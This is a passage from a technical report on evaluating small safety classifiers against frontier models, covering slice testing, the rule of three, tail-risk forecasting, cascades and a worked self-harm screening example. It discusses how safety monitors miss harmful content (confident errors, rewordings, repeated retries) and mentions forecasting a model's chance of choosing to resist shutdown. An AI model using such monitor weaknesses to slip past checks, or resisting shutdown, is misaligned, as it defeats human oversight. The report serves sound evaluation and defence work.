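| | Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | UniGuard-0.6B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight standard tests | 78.4 | 78.0 | not tested |
| ATBench (agents using tools) | 9.8 | 66.4 | 66.5 |
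| PolicyGuardBench (agents and a policy) | 4.3 | 64.8 | 81.8 |
| DynaBench (user-defined policies) | 56.7 | 74.9 | 76.9 |

The two small models differ by at most about a point on the eight standard tests, but by more than 56 points on the two tests with agent records. UniGuard ties with GPT-5.2 on ATBench but is 17 points behind on PolicyGuardBench, so whether it matches GPT-5.2 depends on which agent records the operator cares about.

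The two papers disagree about one of the older guards, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. Its F1 on DynaBench is 3.7 according to Feng and colleagues and 70.4 according to *UniGuard*. For both GPT-5.2 and DynaGuard-4B, the two papers' scores are within five points of each other, so the test cases are probably similar, and the difference may come from how each team prompted the guard or converted its answers. Even the higher score isn't impressive, because flagging all of Feng and colleagues' DynaBench cases would give an F1 of about 66. An operator shouldn't rely on either figure without testing the guard on the operator's own cases.

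### Does the average predict the worst slice?

One good reason to trust averages is that a model that is better overall is often also better on unfamiliar data and on its weakest group. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and compared each model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on data from a different source. The results often lay close to a straight line after the researchers rescaled the accuracies to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%.

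| Task | Different data | R² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | A newly collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | A newly collected test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region only | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photos | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |

An R² of 1 would mean that ordinary accuracy predicted the other accuracy perfectly. The satellite result is the most relevant because it measures each model on the region where it did worst. Models usually lost accuracy on the new data, but those with the same ordinary accuracy lost about the same amount. If language models behaved like this, equal scores on a standard test would be fairly strong evidence of equal scores on the worst group of cases.

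Some of the exceptions are large. On images of tissue from breast cancer patients, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals had accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a new hospital. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

Later studies found other conditions that bend or reverse the line:

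- When a misleading clue is correlated with the label, as the chest drain was, accuracy on one group plotted against accuracy on another can form a curve shaped like a crescent moon, according to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023).
- When many of the training labels are wrong and such a clue is present, models that do better on familiar data can do worse on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows this with images of coloured digits and with satellite images.
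- *Change is Hard* (2023) confirms that average accuracy tracks accuracy on the worst group, but finds that models with higher accuracy on the worst group tend to have lower precision in the worst case.
- *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies data from several sources where the link between source and label changes. Accuracy on the worst group before the change didn't predict accuracy on the worst group afterwards. The comparison covered five training runs that differed only in their random seeds, so there may have been little variation to predict from.

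BoardSafety's six models rank in the same order by overall accuracy as by accuracy on the cases with missing information, the weakest slice, apart from a tie at the bottom. But overall accuracy is a poor guide to which models catch the most violations. The two models with the lowest overall accuracy, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-1B, caught the largest shares, at 84.1% and 80.5%, because they called most cases unsafe.

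The argument for averages is weakest when two models were trained very differently, as is usually the case when parity is claimed. In the wildlife photos, models first trained on a large general image collection lay on a different line from those trained only on the wildlife data. Models on different lines can have the same ordinary accuracy but different accuracies on new data. A small classifier fine-tuned on an operator's labels and a frontier model given only a prompt may well differ in this way. With Fomin's probes for malicious prompts, a tie on familiar datasets similarly disappeared on unseen ones.

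### Small slices and false discoveries

An operator who looks at every slice will find some differences that are due to chance. If a model's true accuracy on a slice is a, its measured accuracy on n cases has a standard error of √(a × (1 − a) / n). For a slice of 20 cases and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points, and the model will score 80% or less about 13% of the time.

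Comparing many slices makes this worse. If two models are each 90% accurate on every slice, make errors independently, and are tested on 50 slices of 20 cases each, their scores will differ by 20 points or more on about three slices by chance.

The published differences between frontier models may be partly noise of this kind. Chen and colleagues compare two models they count as frontier, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MMLU-Pro. The models score 85.2% and 86.2% overall, but 61.9% and 81.0% on questions about anatomical structures, a gap of 19.1 points. Those percentages fit a set of only 21 questions, with 13 right answers for GPT-5.4 and 17 for Claude. Even if Claude got right every question that GPT-5.4 did, so that they differed on only four, all four would favor the same model by chance one time in eight, and this was the largest gap in the comparison.

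To check whether weak slices are real, Chen and colleagues identified them using half of the questions and tested them on the other half. They did the same with four earlier methods, on five models and four benchmarks. In nearly half of those 79 results, the supposedly weak slice scored less than one point below the model's average on the new questions, and in 14 it scored above the average. TIDE's slices stayed weak, scoring between 1.4 and 37.9 points below the average. Chen and colleagues ran the earlier methods themselves, so those methods might have done better with more careful tuning.

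Statistical tests alone don't solve the problem. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) notes that if 100 hypotheses are tested at the usual 5% significance level, about five will pass by chance even if none is true. The number of possible slices also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a message is in English or mentions a medicine, give 59,048 possible slices besides the whole test, because each feature can be required, excluded or ignored.

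To guard against false findings, *SubROC* (2025) searches for slices in one part of the data and tests them on another, comparing each slice with 1,000 random groups of the same size and mix of labels. It then applies a stricter threshold for significance to account for the number of slices it tests. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) sets a budget for the risk of false findings. Each test uses some of it and each significant finding adds to it, so the user can keep testing without deciding the number of slices in advance.

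These corrections also make real failures harder to detect. In the slang example from the start, the new model got 10 more of the 20 messages wrong than the old model, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 40%. If it corrected none of the old model's errors, the p-value is about 0.002. That would be convincing if the operator had tested only this slice. But if the operator had tested 50 slices and divided the 5% significance threshold among them, the threshold for each would be 0.001, and this fall would not be statistically significant.

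The operator can avoid much of this penalty by naming a few slices before the test, such as self-harm, missing information and each major language, and collecting extra cases for them. Confirming that a slice has lost less than a point would take thousands of cases, as calculated earlier, but detecting a collapse takes far fewer. With 40 slang messages instead of 20, the same fall would produce 20 losses and no gains, which would easily meet even the strict limit. Other weak slices found in a search are still worth following up, as long as the operator checks them on new cases before acting on them.

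## Can a test show that severe failures are rare enough?

Forty slang messages are enough to reveal a collapse in performance on slang because failures there are common, but other failures are rare on every kind of input. A guard model that lets through one dangerous request in 100,000 would almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 cases without an error, but would fail about 100 times on ten million such requests. Tail risk is the expected harm from such rare but severe failures.

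### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests, and each test case is an independent random draw from those requests. The chance that the model passes n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

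p ≈ 3 / n

If a test of n independent cases finds no severe failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate at about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million comparable requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
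| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 |

A model that gets through 1,000 cases without a failure may fail far less often than the rate in the table, but the test can't rule out 3,000 failures in a million.

Only dangerous cases count toward a miss rate. In the MHDash test, GPT-4o found all eight conversations with severe risk. The shortcut is too rough for so few cases, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 31% on GPT-4o's miss rate. To show a miss rate below 1 in 100,000, an operator would need about 300,000 dangerous messages. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.05%, the operator would have to search about 600 million random messages to find that many.

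Even a good model can fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in a million, a tenth of the allowed rate, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 cases. After one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, so the operator would need about 470,000 cases in total.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied the rule to eight published test suites. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a run with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 174. The largest suite has 2,100 prompts and can show a rate below 1 in 701. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of completing AdvBench with no failures.

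Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are useless, because a test of this size can give good evidence about common failures, though almost none about rare ones. A run on AdvBench with no failures favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

Developers' reports often omit information needed to apply the rule. A score of "0%" could mean no failures in 50 cases, or 4 in 1,000 after rounding. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and one Anthropic result counted tasks that the model attempted 30 times each. Neither number of attempts can serve as n, because the attempts aren't independent samples of users' requests.

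The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur had no collection of real attacks to compare them with.

Operators can plan for known kinds of failure, so they may worry more about kinds they have never seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for deciding when to stop looking for new kinds. It builds on Good's 1953 estimate that the chance of the next case revealing a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If 1,000 cases reveal five kinds of failure that each appear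 once, that chance is about 0.5%. The method gives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the tester checks it, so the tester can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. An ordinary bound doesn't allow this, because repeated checks give it more chances to fall below the true value by luck.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers of safety-critical software have already run into this limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. A program that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. That is about 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

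Butler and Finelli also considered the shortcut of fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as researchers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to become reliable enough, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Others reached similar conclusions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, notes that testing can show that the rate of unsafe failures is below some limit, but not a limit low enough for aircraft.

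Self-driving cars have the same problem. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show that it does no worse, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. That would take six years for a thousand cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year. By then the developer would probably have changed the software, and the old miles would be weaker evidence about the new version.

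Classifiers are easier to test than cars or aircraft because their tests don't have to run in real time. At 35 milliseconds per case, Airbnb's small model could process 300,000 cases in about three hours. Most of the work is finding the cases and deciding the right answers. Butler and Finelli point out that testing aircraft software also requires this work.

Combining two models may not avoid the problem, because the same messages are often hard for both. If each model misses one dangerous message in 1,000, both will miss the same message only once in a million, provided their errors are independent. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several separately written programs side by side. They argued that the programs might not fail independently, and that no practical experiment could show that they did at such low failure rates.

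### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A clean test treats every passed case alike, although the model may have come much closer to failing on some than on others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict what will happen when many more people use the model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal now may get a harmful answer on another attempt. The method works as follows:

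1. Collect a sample of queries, say 1,000, of the kind that the model will receive in use.
2. For each query, estimate the probability of a bad answer. The direct way is to sample many answers and count the bad ones. A cheaper way is to calculate the probability that the model writes one particular harmful text.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of how rare such queries are (one in 100, one in 1,000 and so on).
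4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, those values follow one of a few standard distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

To illustrate the extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose that one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of a bad answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Even if no query in the test looked dangerous, the worst of 10,000 queries should therefore have about a 1 in 460 (10^−2.67) chance of a bad answer, and the worst of 100,000 about a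 1 in 60 (10^−1.78) chance.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries per substance, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. In most of these tests, only one fixed sentence per substance counted as a "bad answer".

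The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method was still better than fitting a standard curve to all the queries, which had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, and the standard curve did so in 72%.

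Another of their tests is closer to classification. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of instructions, and the researchers forecast the highest probability it would give to an undesirable option, such as resisting shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where the sample contained no probability above 50%.

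All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and that people may start using it in new ways. Their forecasts also cover at most about a thousand times as many queries as the sample, whereas a popular chatbot handles billions. A forecast of trouble is a useful warning, but a forecast of safety deserves less trust because new kinds of queries might not follow the trend.

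Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. Microsoft's language model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" Among 25 rewordings of that question, the highest chance was 19%. A test that included only the original wording would make Phi-4 look extremely safe on this subject.

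Angell and colleagues also reduced the number of samples needed for the second step of the forecast. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer to correct for the change. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so an operator could use it on a small open model but usually not on a commercial frontier model.

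### Asking the same question many times

Standard safety tests usually take one answer per prompt. Broadwater (2026) argues in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* that this hides differences between models. He ran about 225 safety prompts up to 100 times each on GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and two small models, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3n E4B. None of the four is a frontier model. Models with similar benchmark-style scores differed by up to a factor of two in their failure rates under repeated sampling.

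According to Broadwater, failure rates rise with the number of answers per prompt and then level off, so a shallow test "systematically underestimates" the risk. This mixes up two quantities. Suppose a model fails on 1% of its answers to a prompt, independently each time:

| Answers sampled | Chance of seeing at least one failure | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1% |
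| 20 | 18.2% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1% |

Taking more samples makes a tester more likely to see a failure, but it doesn't change the expected failure rate. If a model fails on 1% of its answers to a prompt, the rate measured from three answers will be zero 97% of the time and usually 33% otherwise, which averages to 1%. So a tester who looks at one prompt will usually see the rate start at zero and rise later. The average rate over many prompts shouldn't rise as samples are added, except by chance or because something else about the test has changed.

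The shallow test also showed more than Broadwater suggests. With only three answers per prompt, one of the four models failed 31.9% of the time and the others between about 7% and 11%, so an operator wouldn't need 100 samples to avoid the worst model. The failure rates of the other three already differed by a factor of up to about 1.6. Some of the twofold gap may also arise because the benchmark-style score gives half marks for partial compliance, while the repeated test counts failures.

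Sampling many answers to each request can still reveal differences between models that tie when sampled once. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. The last column shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Harmful on a single answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.6% | 99.5% |
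| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 tie in the first column but differ by ten points in the second. Size doesn't explain the whole pattern, since Olmo 3 did better than the larger Phi-4. None of the five is a frontier model.

The second column is the relevant one for an attacker who can retry thousands of times, because they need only one harmful answer. For people who ask once, the relevant figure is the average failure rate, which can be very low even when the figure in the second column is high.

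Most classifiers in this report return a score without randomly choosing words, so they make practically the same decision each time they receive the same input. Repeating an input 100 times would therefore measure little more than the noise floor. Rewording the message is a better test because real users phrase the same thing in different ways.

### When failures cluster

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 answers to each of 300 prompts and finds no failures. If 1% of all prompts made the model fail every time, there would be a 5% chance that none of them was among the 300. When failures depend on the prompt in this way, the sample size is 300 and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, rather than the 1 in 100,000 that 300,000 independent answers would give.

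Failures cluster strongly by prompt in Broadwater's results. The worst model failed on 31.9% of answers in the shallow test. If those failures had fallen at random across prompts, about 32% of its prompts would have had three clean answers. In fact, about two-thirds did, so the failures were concentrated on the remaining third.

Errors can stay clustered even when the wording of the prompt changes. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the language model Gemma 2 answered 200 medical exam questions under five styles of prompt. On 77 of them (38.5%), it chose the same wrong option all five times. Its accuracy was at least 33%, so if its errors had been independent, it would have got all five answers wrong on no more than about 14% of the questions. Someone who treated agreement among the five answers as a sign of reliability would have trusted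 all 77 wrong answers.

Survey statisticians correct for clustering with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For example, a test might have 1,000 prompts, made up of 100 basic requests in ten versions each. With a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 526 independent ones. If the test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 0.6% instead of 0.3%. Kaur treats this as a rough correction and recommends a statistical model of the clusters when the dependence is strong.

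If a classifier's failures are clustered, a few people may experience most of them, even when the overall failure rate is low. A miss rate of one in 10,000 could mean that everyone faces a small risk, or that the classifier misses almost every message that describes self-harm in one particular way. In the second case, someone who describes it that way could write many times and never see the helpline banner.

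### The worst of several answers

A worst-of-k score is meant to measure unreliability in one number. The tester collects k answers to each question, keeps the lowest score, and averages these scores over all questions.

A worst-of-k score can reveal inconsistent answers, but it doesn't reveal questions that a model always fails. Suppose three models each average 80%. Model A scores 80% on every answer. Model B gives a perfect answer 80% of the time and a useless one 20% of the time, at random. Model C is always perfect on 80% of the questions and always useless on the rest. A's worst-of-5 score is 80%. B's is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, because B scores on a question only if all five answers are perfect. C's is also 80%, even though a fifth of its users get a useless answer every time they ask.

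OpenAI's HealthBench includes a test of this kind. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, and doctors wrote the scoring criteria. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), worst-case performance on HealthBench is about a third lower than average performance. That drop would take o3, a frontier model when OpenAI released it in 2025, from about 60% to 40%.

When OpenAI compared large and smaller models, it reported average scores:

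| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% |

The 120-billion-parameter model almost ties with o3 on both tests. The 20-billion-parameter model is well behind, though it beats GPT-4o, which is older and more expensive. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the compact GPT-4.1 nano also scored higher than GPT-4o and cost 25 times less to run.

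In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, performs about as well as the company's latest frontier models on an aggregate of health tests. OpenAI gave no worst-of-k comparison, so the models could still differ in how bad their occasional bad answers are. It also reported that the share of health answers with a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months, but it didn't give the share itself, so readers can't tell whether such errors are now rare.

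A smaller model can be more consistent than a larger one. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, had eight models collect trade records from a simulated service that sometimes failed or returned duplicates. Each run used a different random pattern of faults. GPT-4o had the fifth-highest average score but scored 0 out of 1 on its worst run. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Zhang and colleagues describe as smaller, never scored below 0.787. Both are general-purpose models, and collecting records isn't a safety task, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a larger model will do better on its worst run.

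### Isn't the frontier model just as untested?

An operator who requires 300,000 test cases without a miss from a small model has probably never required this of the frontier model it would replace. Ordinary testing can't show that the frontier model misses fewer than one dangerous message in 100,000 either. It seems unfair to reject the small model for lacking evidence that the frontier model also lacks, so the operator should ask how much worse the small model is, if at all.

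That question is fairer, but two separate tests with no failures aren't enough to answer it. If both models pass 1,000 cases, each could have a failure rate anywhere from zero to 0.3%, and one could easily fail ten times as often as the other. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model. The number of prompts needed rises in inverse proportion to the failure rates, so telling 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 200,000 would take about 3.7 million per model.

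If both models run on the same messages, a person only has to label the ones on which the models disagree. Suppose an operator runs both on 300,000 random messages, reads every disagreement, and finds no dangerous message that the frontier model caught and the small one missed. By the rule of three, the operator can be about 95% confident that switching to the small model would add fewer than one new miss per 100,000 messages.

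That result is weaker than it sounds, because at OpenAI's rate of 0.05%, only about 150 of the 300,000 messages would be dangerous. The small model could therefore still miss up to 2% of the dangerous messages that the frontier model catches. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 dangerous messages without a new miss, or about six million random ones. This is hard, but much more realistic than 600 million.

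A comparison like this can't reveal dangerous messages that both models miss. If the frontier model misses too many, a small model that matches it does too. The reply therefore supports replacing one model with another in a system that already works well enough, but it doesn't show that either model is safe enough for a new system.

The operator may also know more about one model than the other. If the frontier model has screened real messages for a year, and the operator can learn about serious misses afterwards, that record covers far more cases than any test. The small model has no such record, so the operator would have to build one, for example through a staged release. The frontier model's record is less useful if the developer has updated the model several times during the year, because each new version may fail on different messages.

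## What evidence would justify the small model in a safety role?

A small model's biggest advantage in a safety role may be that an operator can afford to run it on every message. Suppose the budget covers a frontier model on only 10% of messages, picked at random. With 95% recall, the frontier model would catch 9.5% of all dangerous messages, while a small model with 85% recall that reads every message would catch 85%.

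A model with recall r that reads a share g of the traffic catches g × r of the dangerous messages. To match the small model here, the frontier model would have to read 0.85 / 0.95 of the traffic, or about 89%.

The small model also raises more false alarms because it reads more. If both models have a false alarm rate of 1%, the small one raises about 10,000 per million messages and the frontier model about 1,000. The higher number is probably fine if a flag only brings up a helpline banner, but not if a person has to read every flagged message.

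### When the coverage argument fails

If the operator can afford to run the frontier model on every message, the comparison is between its 95% recall and the small model's 85%. The frontier model misses 25 of the 500 dangerous messages, and the small model misses 75.

The argument can also fail if the small model misses the worst cases. Suppose 25 of the 500 messages state a plan for suicide, and the small model misses all 25 but catches 425 of the other 475. Its recall is still 85%. The frontier model, reading a tenth of the traffic, would catch two or three of the 25, but about 380 fewer of the others than the small model. The frontier model would be the better choice only if missing a stated plan were more than about 160 times as bad as missing another dangerous message. Some people would accept that ratio. This pattern is plausible, since the small RoBERTa model in the MHDash test missed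 all eight conversations with severe risk. But a small model needs only 9.5% recall on the worst cases to catch as many of them as the frontier model would from a tenth of the traffic.

Random sampling has one advantage, which is that a message's chance of being selected doesn't depend on how it is written. If someone sends 20 dangerous messages, there is an 88% chance that the frontier model checks at least one. A small model that fails on that person's writing style could miss all 20.

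An operator can also run the small model on every message and use it to choose which ones to send to the large model.

### Cascades

In a cascade, the small model processes every message, labels the clear cases itself and passes the doubtful ones to a larger model. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of AI models that read brain scans, traces the idea to Chow's reject option, a rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes the usual two-model version, in which the small model's answer stands if its confidence in its top label is at or above a threshold, and the large model's answer is used otherwise.

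*Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) gives the average cost per message, where ρ is the share that goes to the large model:

Cost = cost of small model + ρ × cost of large model

If the large model costs 30 times as much as the small one and reads 10% of messages, the cascade costs 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 4 units per message, compared with 30 for the large model alone.

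The accuracy depends on what happens to the messages that go up. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) proves that:

Cascade accuracy = small model's accuracy + ρ × (large model's accuracy − small model's accuracy, both on the passed messages)

Suppose the small model is 90% accurate overall and passes the 20% of messages it finds hardest to the large model. If the small model is 65% accurate on those messages and the large model is 90% accurate, the cascade's accuracy is 90% + 0.2 × 25 points, or 95%. The cascade can beat the large model alone only if the small model is more accurate than the large one on the messages it keeps. An operator should therefore usually expect to lose a little accuracy in exchange for a large saving.

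The weak point is that the small model never passes its confident errors to the large model. Suppose the small model that misses 75 of 500 dangerous messages is unsure about 40 of those 75 and confident that the other 35 are safe. If the large model catches 30 of the 40, recall rises from 85% to 91%. Even a perfect large model could raise it only to 93%, because it would never receive the other 35.

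### How well do cascades work?

*Confidence-Gated Cloud-Edge Cascade Triage via Variational Risk Minimization for Medical Imaging* (2026) reports an encouraging result for a system in which a compact model read each medical image and passed uncertain cases to the larger model used to train it. The researchers chose the thresholds for passing cases on using separate data and kept them fixed for the test.

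| | Area under the ROC curve, main test | Same, data from other sources | Share passed up | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact model alone | 0.842 | 0.806 | 0% | 14 ms |
| Large model alone | 0.962 | 0.915 | 100% | 450 ms |
| Cascade | 0.941 | 0.892 | 20.3% | 103 ms |

The cascade closes about four-fifths of the gap between the two models, even on data from other sources. But the area under the curve doesn't show how many serious cases the compact model got wrong with high confidence.

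*ELICITED* (2026) examines errors of that kind by testing how well language models judge the urgency of emergency patients through conversation. Most models with enough severe errors to compare were about as confident, or more so, when they badly underestimated the urgency as when they were right. A cascade built on one of these models would let many of its worst errors through. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made such errors, but this helps little because they are large models and a cascade relies on the confidence of its first and cheapest model.

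One small model in the study, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma 1.5, never used the two least urgent of the five levels, so it made no severe errors of this type. This is safe, but it makes the model useless for deciding who can wait longest.

The way a system measures confidence also matters, because a cascade accepts the small model's answer without further checking when confidence is high. *Answer or Defer?* tested nine methods of estimating confidence on five models and three sets of medical questions, and found that the methods differed most in this high-confidence range.

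Several developers have built cascades for AI safety. *HaloGuard 1.0* proposes its 0.8-billion-parameter guard for every request, a larger version for borderline cases, and human review for whatever remains uncertain. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) puts the cascade inside one monitor, which reads a language model's internal activations and adds calculations that need more compute only while its score is neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a three-stage system that starts with simple classifiers on an ordinary processor and ends with a 130-million-parameter language model. The paper lists confident errors among the failures found in its tests.

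An operator can limit the damage by making the rule one-sided, so that the small model can flag a message alone but needs very high confidence to call one safe. The operator can also send the large model a random sample of the messages that the small one confidently called safe. This check is slow because, with 35 confident misses per million messages, a 1% sample would contain one miss for about every three million messages. *ConfTriage* (2026), a system for judging lung nodules, sends doubtful cases from a general language model to a specialised deep-learning model. It recommends checking the language model's stated confidence before any clinical use and keeping the option of referring cases to a human reader.

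### One replacement decision from start to finish

Suppose the operator of a companion chatbot uses a frontier model to screen all of its million messages a day for signs of self-harm, so the coverage argument doesn't apply. The operator wants to switch to a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters. The numbers below are invented, except for OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.05%, which gives 500 dangerous messages a day. The operator first records the date and the exact version of each model, since a result against one version may not hold against the next.

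The operator then lists the harms. If the classifier misses a message, someone in danger doesn't see the helpline banner. A false alarm shows the banner to someone who doesn't need it, and too many of them may teach people to ignore it. *CRS-Triage* (2026), a system for sorting emergency patients, penalises underestimating urgency more than overestimating it. Similarly, the operator might treat a missed message as being as bad as 1,000 false alarms, or 10,000 if the message states a plan, because some misses are more serious than others. These figures are judgements, so clinicians should help to set them.

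The operator next chooses the critical slices and a margin for the loss of recall on each: 2 points for stated plans, 3 for users under 18, and 5 each for Spanish and for slang. If 25 messages a day state a plan, a 2-point margin allows one more person every two days to write about a plan and see no banner. Expressing the margin as a number of people makes it harder to pick a generous one without noticing. A zero margin isn't practical, because no finite test can rule out a tiny loss.

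The operator now needs fresh cases from its own traffic, written after the developers finished training both models. If the models disagree on 10% of cases, the sample-size formula for non-inferiority tests gives about 1,500, 700, 250 and 250 dangerous messages for the four slices. Finding 1,500 stated plans at 25 a day would take at least two months. The operator also can't rely on the old model's flags to find these messages, because a set of flagged messages would contain none of that model's misses and its recall would appear to be 100%. User reports, broad keyword searches, a third model and random samples can all help find the messages it missed.

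Both models then run on the same cases, with thresholds set to give the same false alarm rate. At least two people with clinical training read every disagreement, without knowing which model flagged the message. They also read a random sample of the messages that both models called safe, because errors the models share don't produce disagreements. If the models disagree on 10,000 of a million ordinary messages, and each message takes 30 seconds to read, each reader needs about 83 hours for the disagreements alone.

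Here are the results for the dangerous messages, each counted in only one slice. The upper limit is the largest plausible loss of recall given the data.

| Slice | Messages | Only old model caught | Only new model caught | Loss of recall (points) | Upper limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plans | 1,500 | 60 | 66 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Under 18 | 700 | 30 | 33 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 3 |
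| Spanish | 250 | 12 | 11 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Slang | 250 | 31 | 9 | 8.8 | 13.0 | 5 |
| All | 2,700 | 133 | 119 | 0.5 | 1.5 | none set |

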